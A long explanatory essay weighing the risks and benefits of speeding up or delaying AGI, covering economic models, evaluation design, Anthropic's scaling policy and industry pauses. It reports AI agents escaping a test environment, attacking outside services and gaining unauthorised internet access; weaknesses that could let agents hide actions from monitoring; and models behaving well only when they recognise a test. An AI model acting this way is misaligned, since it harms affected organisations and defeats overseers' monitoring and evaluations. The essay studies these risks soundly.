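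In the two-stage example, suppose safety research halves the danger of the late stage every five years until that stage begins. At double speed, the late stage begins ten years sooner, with a hazard rate of 8% instead of 2%. Although the stage lasts only half as long, the total risk from both stages rises from 0.30 to 0.45, and the chance of survival falls from 74% to 64%. This seems to describe the risk of a takeover by superintelligence better than a model in which danger depends only on the level of technology. Researchers can learn some things only from more capable systems, but they still need time to use what they learn.

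*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives another reason to build superintelligence sooner. Superintelligence could help people survive synthetic biology and other dangerous technologies if it arrives before them. If it arrives later, people have to face those dangers without its help and then face AI as well. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, today's hazard rate is about 0.1% a year. If all of that came from dangers that superintelligence would remove, a two-year delay would add 0.2 percentage points of risk. The hazard rate would have to be above about 1.3% a year for the added risk to outweigh the 2.6 points the researcher expects from losing two years of research.

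In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that people who want to reduce total risk should prefer faster AI development if it speeds up all technology, if risk does not rise much faster than the speed of progress, and if governments balance safety and consumption well. They add that their result does not apply to slowing particular parts of AI development. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* reports that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may well be high. This is a good argument against stopping all progress forever, but it doesn't settle whether the researcher should publish a technique that mainly speeds up AI.

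### When progress brings the end closer

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks what would happen if all progress came a year sooner. Suppose humanity has ten years left, and the quality of life rises steadily from 1 in the first year to 10 in the last, for a total of 55. With progress a year ahead, people skip the year at quality 1. If the date of the end is fixed, perhaps because an asteroid will hit the Earth, they gain a year at quality 11 and the total rises to 65. If the end comes from a technology that they now invent a year sooner, no extra year replaces the one they skipped, and the total falls to 54.

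Ord doesn't conclude that progress is bad, since he doesn't know which kind of end is more likely. But if launching AGI caused a catastrophe, the victims would die earlier if people had built AGI sooner, even if the speed of progress didn't affect people's chance of surviving the launch.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long people should keep using an AI that makes them richer but might kill them. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. People can stop using it at any time and keep what they have gained. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption, because they are accepting a 1% risk of death for 10% more consumption. At the start, they value a year of life at about six times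 their yearly consumption.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of additional money shrinks as people get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of *risk aversion*. When it is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but when it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last and well-being approaches a ceiling. The figures below follow from Jones's rule.

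| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

People with a coefficient of 1 would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 55 times as rich, while those with a coefficient of 2 would stop within five years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds, in a model where extinction risk grows with consumption, that people with a coefficient above 1 should tolerate very little risk, however fast the economy grows. Jones finds that people should accept more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because extra years don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does.

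Adding future generations to Jones's simple model doesn't change the answer if they also enjoy the higher consumption, because they add to the possible gains as well as the possible losses. It changes the answer a great deal if they would have become equally rich anyway, because they then gain nothing from AI arriving sooner but still lose everything if it causes extinction. Bostrom's argument for delay depends on this second assumption.

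Tom Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include the option of pausing first. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

### Acting when unsure which view is right

Someone may be unsure whether to count only people alive today (the person-affecting view) or future people as well (the impersonal view). One approach is to give each view a weight and add up the results, but this requires a common scale. Suppose one percentage point of extinction risk counts as equally bad on both views. Saving people alive today by hurrying counts on the person-affecting view, but hardly at all on the impersonal one. The table uses real death rates and assumes that AI would save nearly everyone who would otherwise die during a delay.

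| Choice | Effect on extinction risk | Value of earlier arrival to people alive today | When to choose the slower option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried researcher: bring AGI two years closer | Adds 2.6 points | Under 1 point | Always |
| Optimist: bring AGI two years closer | Adds 1.04 points | About 1.1 points | If the impersonal view has more than about 5% of the weight |
| Barnett: delay AI by ten years | Removes 1 point | About 6.5 points | If the impersonal view has more than about 85% |
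| Barnett: delay AI by one year | Removes 10 points | About 0.7 points | Always |

Giving even a small weight to future generations reverses the optimist's decision, but Barnett can give them considerable weight and still refuse a ten-year delay that lowers the risk by only one percentage point.

Counting lives directly gives very different results. One percentage point of extinction risk equals an expected loss of at least 10^21 future lives, compared with about 620 million deaths during a ten-year delay. Even someone who gives the impersonal view a one-in-a-trillion chance of being correct should therefore accept the delay. Many people would object that a view they almost entirely reject shouldn't determine their decision just because it involves larger numbers. Treating extinction as equally bad on both views avoids this problem, but someone who accepts the impersonal view can reasonably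 complain that it ignores most of what extinction would destroy.

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves suggest treating a decision as a negotiation between parts of a person that hold different moral theories. On AI, the two parts might agree fairly easily because they want different things. The part that cares about future people would give up a great deal to reduce extinction risk but loses almost nothing if AGI comes two years later. The part that cares only about people alive today mainly wants fewer of them to die in the meantime. The optimist could therefore let AGI come two years later and fund research on aging instead.

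## Testing the hope before acting on it

So far, the worried researcher and the optimist have based every decision on their initial probabilities. If they could learn more by waiting a year, they should also consider the value of being able to change their minds. Economists call this *option value*. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it favors waiting when a decision can't be undone and better information is coming. For example, a developer who leaves a wild valley alone can still build there next year, but can't restore the valley after building on it.

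### Waiting a year for a test

Suppose a company has a new AI system that is 80% likely to be safe. Launching it gains 100 units if the system is safe and loses 200 if it is dangerous, and nobody can reverse the launch. Launching now is worth 80 − 40 = 40 on average. If the company waits a year, a safe launch gains only 95, because people go without the benefits in the meantime. Launching next year is then worth 76 − 40 = 36 on average, so waiting looks like a mistake.

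But suppose a test will be ready by then. It catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and the company will launch only if the system passes.

| Result after a year | Chance | Value if it happens | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe system passes, company launches | 72% | 95 | 68.4 |
| Dangerous system passes, company launches | 2% | −200 | −4 |
| System fails, company doesn't launch | 26% | 0 | 0 |

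Waiting is now worth 64.4, much more than the 40 from launching at once. With the same rate of false alarms, a test that caught only 30% of dangerous systems would still justify the wait. Waiting would also be better even if it used up a third of the benefits of a safe launch.

The answer changes if the company can withdraw a dangerous system after losing only 20 units. Launching at once is then worth 76, and waiting is worth 68. It also changes if the company would launch whatever the test showed, because waiting is then worth only 36. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that being able to decide in stages doesn't by itself create an option. The firm also needs a real right to decide later, limited losses until then, and a later decision that could go either way. A pause that ends on a fixed date regardless of what researchers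 find has no option value, although they can still use the time to make the system safer.

Competition can also make waiting unattractive. Suppose a rival has an even chance of taking the whole market during the year, and the company pays for a catastrophe only if its own system causes it. The company would then wait only if a catastrophe cost it more than 241 units, compared with about 64 without the rival. That is more than the total harm in the example. *The Suicide Region* (2025) derives a similar threshold for the liability that would make waiting worthwhile again in the race to AGI. But no court can collect damages after human extinction, so a company would have to pay for the risk beforehand, perhaps through insurance.

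### Which losses are permanent

Deaths during a delay are also irreversible. Waiting still has option value, but these deaths have to count against it. At the real death rate, about 0.75% of people would die during the year and miss the benefits of a safe launch, well below the 5% subtracted in the example.

A pause may also turn into a permanent ban. In the example, waiting is still better if the chance of this is below about 38%. If the test catches only half of dangerous systems, the limit falls to about 17%.

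Someone who agrees with Soares that never building AGI would lose nearly all of the future's value should worry more about a ban, since they would consider it almost as bad as extinction. For them, a failed test helps only if researchers can then repair the system. Suppose a safe launch is worth 100, extinction and a permanent ban are both worth nothing, and a year's delay hardly matters. Launching now is worth 80. If 80% of failed systems are safe after repair, testing first is worth about 93. The company should then wait only if the chance of a permanent ban is below about 14%.

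The asymmetry is clearer for the researcher with the training technique. She can keep it private this year and still publish it next year, but she can't take it back once it's published. Waiting means losing the safety gains from earlier use, and somebody else may publish first. If she expects to learn within the year whether the technique works on stronger models, she may have reason to wait even if publishing now looks slightly better than never publishing.

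### Learning by waiting and learning by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be disastrous. In the paper's main example, the chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it arrives, half of the industries using the technology can't go back to the old one, and the damage in each of these is between one and five times its output. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

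The table, calculated from their formula, shows the share of industries that should be using the technology if it raises economic growth from 2% a year to 2.6% or 3.8%.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Share using it, 2.6% growth | Share using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
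| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

The more productive of two technologies should spread more slowly after the first few decades. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth raises the possible losses. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

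In this model, faster growth should speed up adoption in industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Adoption could also be faster if rules or other measures prevented misuse. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, so a government might tax the technology or keep it out of the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen. But the model's economy survives its disaster, so the 40 to 60 years aren't an estimate of how long people should wait to launch superintelligence.

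The result also depends on people learning at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harms appear only if people use the technology.

The next table applies his setup to invented numbers. Full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 3 if the technology is harmful, and the second period counts 10% less. When people learn by using it, full use in the first period reveals any harm for certain, and half use gives a 50% chance of revealing it. In the last column, a laboratory catches half of harmful technologies without anyone using them. (The January 2024 manuscript has a sign error in its formula for reversible adoption, so these figures come directly from the payoffs.)

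| Chance that it is harmful | First-period use if nobody can learn anything | If people learn by use and can reverse it | If people learn by use and can't reverse it | If a laboratory tests it and people can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 30% | Full | Full | 59% | None |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% | None |
| 40% | None | Full | None | None |

If the chance of harm is 30%, whether people should use the technology fully, partly or not at all depends only on how they learn and whether they can go back. At 40%, they should accept an expected loss in the first period if they can go back, because they will know by the second period whether to continue. This is a strong argument for moving quickly when mistakes can be repaired.

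Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. A laboratory can study what a system does directly, but has more trouble predicting how millions of people will adjust to it. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives the replacement of workers as an example of a harm that is hard to assess before real use. His argument does little to support launching a superintelligence to find out whether it kills everyone, because if it did, nobody would be left to use the answer. People can learn about stronger systems by using weaker ones, but only if both fail in the same ways. Gans also wants governments to support several designs for AI, so that people have something to switch to if the leading one proves harmful.

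In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. They imagine a company that may know more than its regulator and that gains more from success, or loses less from harm, than society does. They show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. The regulator caps how far the company can scale up the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as news arrives. If the company chooses to stay below the cap, it does so because it values being able to stop later, and its caution also helps everyone else. The regulator never has a reason to abandon the policy halfway through.

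Koh and Sanguanmoo's basic model leaves out safety research, but they say it can be added by letting a dangerous technology become safe over time, at a rate that may fall as its scale grows. Slow scaling then gives people time to fix the technology as well as information. But to set the cap, the regulator has to decide what it would do if it controlled the technology itself. That decision depends on the probability of catastrophe, which people disagree about.

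These models treat quiet years as reassuring, even though a catastrophe may already be on its way. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies dangers such as melting ice sheets, where people cross an unknown threshold and see the consequences only later. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people have already crossed one, and the consequences take five years to appear on average. A quiet year lowers that chance only to 17%.

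Liski and Salanié find that what people should do next depends on whether restraint would still reduce the damage. If it would, they may do best to cut back sharply and resume once they are more confident that no disaster is coming. If restraint would achieve little, a higher chance that disaster is already coming can justify taking more risk, since people may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. It is dangerous to assume that the second case applies to AI, because someone who wrongly gives up hope may cause the catastrophe.

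### Bostrom's tests before launch

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly assumes that people know how risky a launch would be, but it also considers what happens if they don't. In that case, AGI's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Safety work then reduces the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later, as in his model of a pause after AGI. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, researchers test the system. It fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 16% risk passes 84% of the time.

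In his first scenario, AGI already exists. At the rates of progress he assumes, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen to 40%. People should lower their estimate to about 24% if the system passes and raise it to about 64% if it fails. The next tests come further apart, after roughly seven months, 1.7 years and six years, because safety work slows down.

People follow a rule that bases the launch date on test results, instead of choosing a date in advance. In this scenario, systems that began with a 1% risk launch after 1.4 years on average, and those that began with a 99% risk launch after 8.9 years. The next table compares the best rule with the best fixed date for someone who gets no test results. All waits start at the arrival of AGI, and the first column gives the yearly rate at which risk falls once the quick gains are over.

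| Scenario | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AGI exists now, 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 2: AGI exists now, 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 3: AGI in five years, 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 4: AGI in five years, 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
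| 8: AGI in 20 years, 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Testing doesn't always make the launch safer. In scenario 2, people without tests wait 6.3 years in case the system is dangerous. With tests, they launch some systems much sooner, and a few of those turn out to be dangerous. Bostrom still rates this as an improvement of about 3%, because he counts the interests of people alive today, and fewer of them die waiting. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would wait longer after a failed test but would seldom launch sooner because of a pass.

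The improvement is below 4% in all eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He also leaves out one of the main benefits of testing, which is that a failure can show researchers what to work on next.

### What would test the low-risk hope

Bostrom's tests can separate a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they are poor at comparing small risks. The engineer who joined a leading company puts the risk at 1%, while the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey puts it at 10%. A system would pass one of these tests 99% of the time if the engineer is right and 90% if the median researcher is, so a single pass is only slight evidence for her estimate. Ten passes in a row favor it by only about 2.6 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take 32 in a row, and in Bostrom's first scenario researchers run only four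 tests in about six years.

A better test would have results that differ more depending on whether the hope is true. Polite chatbots are weak evidence, because people expect them whether alignment is easy or hard. Researchers could learn more from experiments like these:

- They train a model to behave well in some situations, then check its behavior in very different ones, where misbehaving would pay and nothing suggests a test.
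- One team secretly trains a harmful aim into a model, and another team tries to find it. If the second team often fails, a clean result on an ordinary model means less.
- They repeat both experiments on more capable models to see whether the failures become rarer or only harder to detect.

Optimists and pessimists should write down what they expect before each experiment. Otherwise an optimist can dismiss every failure as a bug that someone will fix, and a pessimist can dismiss every success by saying the model was too weak to be dangerous.

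The worried researcher can use her three cases to work out what an experiment's result would change. Earlier, she refused an action that would bring AGI two years closer, because its benefits were worth only a 2-point cut in risk and the lost research time would add 2.6 points. Suppose she first runs an experiment that today's models would pass 90% of the time if alignment is easy, 50% in the middling case and 20% in the hard case.

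| | Chance of this result | Easy, middling, hard afterwards | Risk added by losing two years | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experiment | | 50%, 30%, 20% | 2.6 points | Refuse |
| Pass | 64% | 70%, 23%, 6% | 1.9 points | Accept |
| Fail | 36% | 14%, 42%, 44% | 3.8 points | Refuse |

The experiment is worth running because it could change her decision. It wouldn't help her decide whether to publish the original technique, since she also needs to know how much that technique reduces the risk. To find out, she would have to test it on stronger models than the ones she developed it on. She can do much of this in private, before she gives up any research time.

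### How far to trust a pass

The researcher's table is reliable only if models behave the same way during an experiment as they do elsewhere. Some current models recognize that they are being tested, and a few have written this in the reasoning they produce before answering. A model may then behave well only because it has learned what testers reward.

Suppose models recognize the researcher's experiment as a test half the time, and always pass when they do. The pass rates rise to 95%, 75% and 60%. After a pass, she should now think alignment is 58% likely to be easy, instead of 70%. The lost research time would add 2.3 points of risk, so she should still refuse. A failure would be as strong evidence as before, but half as likely.

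A high score can mislead even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, as it did with the alignment methods that Claude tuned on a single test. A model that refuses every request may also look safe without showing how it would behave on a real task.

Running several tests helps developers less if the tests share a weakness. Three tests that each miss 30% of dangerous systems would together miss fewer than 3% if their errors were independent, but they would still miss 30% if they all missed the same systems. This is why Bowkis and colleagues worry about combining evidence.

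Failures are usually more informative than passes when a test measures whether a model will misbehave, since a model trying to appear safe has no reason to fail. When a test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon, success is usually more informative. It shows that the model has the ability, while a model that fails may lack the ability, need better instructions, or be holding back.

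## What AI companies' decisions and safety records show

Anyone who gives up research time now because they expect a company to be careful later is relying on that company. Anthropic is the clearest case, because its founders feared advanced AI and then built some of the most capable models.

### Anthropic's reasons for building AI

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, methods that already existed, such as RLHF, are largely enough, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is plausible, but people can prevent it with a large scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. These scenarios are close to the worried researcher's easy, middling and hard cases, except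 that Anthropic doesn't say how likely it thinks each is.

Like the researcher, Anthropic expects its safety work to matter most in scenarios between the optimistic and pessimistic ones. If the pessimistic scenario is true, it plans to collect evidence of that and raise the alarm so that others can stop development. But it warns that a pessimistic world may look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. It therefore says it should act as if it may be in a pessimistic world until it has enough evidence that it isn't.

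Anthropic argues that alignment research needs an organization that cares about safety and can build the largest models. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that proving it will require them.

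Anthropic admits that this kind of safety research could speed up a dangerous technology. In 2023 it generally did not publish its capabilities research. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, but used it for safety research and released Claude to the public only after the gap between Claude and other companies' public models had narrowed.

The experiments in which Claude searched for alignment methods support part of this argument, since earlier models couldn't have done that work. But researchers can study a powerful model without working for a company that races to build the next one. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside groups examine their internal systems, though these groups depend on the companies' permission.

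Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives a broader defense in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applying the safer-AI hope to a whole company. He argues that the people who build AI can change the odds of disaster, so building it is not like rolling dice. He thinks Anthropic can make the entire industry safer through a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety methods and compete with it for employees who care about safety. Amodei asks candidates who accept a job because of one of Anthropic's practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

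Amodei also concedes that a leading company has more influence on others but speeds up the whole field. The software researcher Andy Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, that the essay left out the company's own incentives, though its founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster. He also complained that it didn't explain why other companies would pay attention to the company's safety research.

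The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. If the accusation is right, the people who joined or funded Anthropic on that understanding helped speed up AI more than they had agreed to.

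### How rivals change each other's caution

A simple race model shows why it matters whether a careful company joins. Suppose several equally able companies each choose a speed. A company's chance of winning is its speed divided by the companies' total speed, but going faster also makes its AI more dangerous. If a company going at speed 20 wins, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. Each company values its own safe win at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. The table uses invented numbers to show the risk of catastrophe when each company chooses the best speed for itself, given what the others do.

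| Number of companies | If a rival's safe win is worth 0 | If it is worth 0.5 | If it is worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 44% | 29% | 7% |

A company with no rivals would have no reason to hurry. With more rivals, each company is less cautious because its caution is more likely to let a less careful rival win. But the risk depends even more on how much the companies mind losing. With two companies, raising the value each places on a rival's safe win from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the risk by three-quarters. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first raises the risk, at least in a race against those states, because it treats losing to them as worse.

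Suppose a third company joins a race between two others, each of which values a rival's safe win at 0.5. If the newcomer behaves like the others, the risk rises from 20% to 25%. If it goes at speed 10 instead, the other two speed up from 20 to 22 and the risk stays at about 20%. A slower newcomer barely reduces the risk by having a chance of winning, so the case for joining depends on changing what the other companies do.

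Sharing safety methods may not be enough to reduce risk. If someone publishes a method that halves the danger at every speed, the companies in this model go twice as fast and the risk stays the same. A real company may not have the chips to go twice as fast, and would then keep some of the safety gain. But the model suggests that the Race to the Top needs rules or norms that stop companies from using safety gains to go faster.

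### The promise to pause

Anthropic tried to create such a norm in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version defined a catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). The policy set capability levels and the safeguards a model would need at each. Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, delay releasing them, or both, whenever it couldn't comply with the safety procedures. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

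In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the promise, which it summarized as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and long-term benefit* had called the company's presentation misleading, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the writer didn't expect one.

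Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed the promise. It relies instead on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review. According to Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

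The race model supports this argument when several companies are close together. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and it withdrew the promise when competition made it harder to keep, which is when a promise to pause matters most. Under Bostrom's rates of safety progress, hurrying to AGI in order to pause later is safer only if the full pause has about an even chance of happening, and a promise the company can withdraw does little to make the pause that likely.

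In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits the policy, before Anthropic weakened it, with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. He notes that two state laws, SB 53 in California and RAISE in New York, then adopted the idea. This is probably the best evidence for the Race to the Top, but it shows only that companies copied a framework. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic has since given up on firm barriers to releasing models and relies instead on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

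### What the incidents of 2026 say about the risk

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

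In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access without permission. By late October the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research found weaknesses that could have let agents hide some of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

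These incidents weaken the hope that AI is less dangerous than it looks, but how much depends on how likely each person thought they were. The worried researcher puts the overall risk at 35%. Suppose she thinks something like the Hugging Face attack had a 30% chance of happening by now if alignment is easy, 70% in the middling case and 90% in the hard case. She should then raise her estimate to about 52%. But if she thinks poor security made an incident likely however hard alignment is, her figures may be 80%, 90% and 95%, and her estimate should rise only to about 38%.

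A hundred affected organizations is a lot, but calculating how often agents behave this way would require knowing how many tasks they carried out. The count could also miss some incidents, because it includes only those OpenAI found while reviewing its own models' activity.

Amodei is less worried about the damage in July than about what a more capable group of agents with similar aims could do. He fears that within six to 12 months such a group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would meet the definition of a catastrophe in Anthropic's 2023 policy, though it would be far less severe than killing everyone. His forecast depends on capability rising quickly while alignment stays much the same, which is the situation he wants to prevent.

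METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers said that much of the speedup was probably due to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If alignment research hasn't sped up as much, each month now moves companies further toward dangerous systems than a month did in 2025, without a matching increase in safety work.

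Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. These people see evidence that outsiders don't. But "many" could mean a small minority, and a model that does what its developers intend can still be unsafe to release because criminals would misuse it.

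No incident in 2026 was a catastrophe, which is very weak evidence that AI is less dangerous than it looks, because hardly anyone expected that year's models to kill everyone. If an optimist had put the chance of that happening in 2026 at 0.1% and a pessimist at 1%, a year without it would favor the optimist by only about 1.01 to 1.

OpenAI's security tests after the September incident are a little more informative. Teams of its agents tried to escape from their restricted environments, and some reached the internet. The company says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their actions from its monitors. That is somewhat reassuring about current monitoring, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a more capable agent could exploit more difficult routes.

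These decisions and safety records provide little evidence about whether AI is less dangerous than it looks. To judge whether Anthropic's methods make models safer, people would have to compare its rate of incidents with OpenAI's for similar models doing similar work. If Anthropic's incidents were less severe, as Amodei stated, the reason could be better alignment, better security or luck.

### Giving time back

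In 2026, some of the people who had been speeding up AI asked for the option to slow it down. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing this research, but did not say that anyone should use them yet. The signatories include Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and John Schulman, whose team may have built ChatGPT.

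Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which says that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. His main reasons are the Hugging Face attack and the start of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. He wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and democratic countries to then coordinate on safety standards and limits. Finally, he wants an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. He argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment.

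Amodei doesn't think a pause would have made sense in 2023. Models then couldn't deceive people or act in the world in any significant way, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a strong version of Christiano's view that time for alignment research is worth more later than earlier. The argument applies to research that needs capable models, but not to the conceptual work Soares wanted those years for, which wouldn't depend on such models. Amodei is also judging years that his own company spent building more capable models.

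Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. What the companies have actually stopped is more limited:

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
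| Anthropic, November 2026 | The first main stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, announced in November 2026 | Use of each new frontier model to make future models more capable | 14 days per model |

After the summer pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer because it wanted more evidence of alignment first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The end of that hold therefore depended partly on what researchers found. The September pause ended on October 1, once the company had fixed the weaknesses its agents had discovered.

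Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was delaying the start of training from November to January. It said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. The company says it used the time to fix over 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were due to follow.

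More people can finish much of this work sooner. It may prevent thefts and escapes, but six weeks is very little time for the conceptual research that Soares thinks needs decades. By the worried researcher's figures, delaying the entire field by six weeks would lower the risk by about 0.15 percentage points. Anthropic's delay should lower it by less, because smaller experiments continued inside the company and its rivals could keep training.

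Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how short the 14-day waiting period is. He imagines six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, for which the waits would total 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would total about 12 to 18 months over six generations. Only the legally required wait would come close to the year or two he asks for. Even that total is an upper limit, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

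### Doubts about the pauses

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the six-week delay happened, because only the company knew the original date and will decide when its safety work is good enough. The post accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its IPO prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. But it notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models followed on November 9, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

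The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although funds that track stock indexes also had to buy them that day. A company that gains from announcing a pause may still be sincere, but its announcement is weaker evidence that it would accept a large loss for safety. Amodei has described a bigger sacrifice, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Holding back a release limits misuse and may dampen competition, but the company can still keep developing its models.

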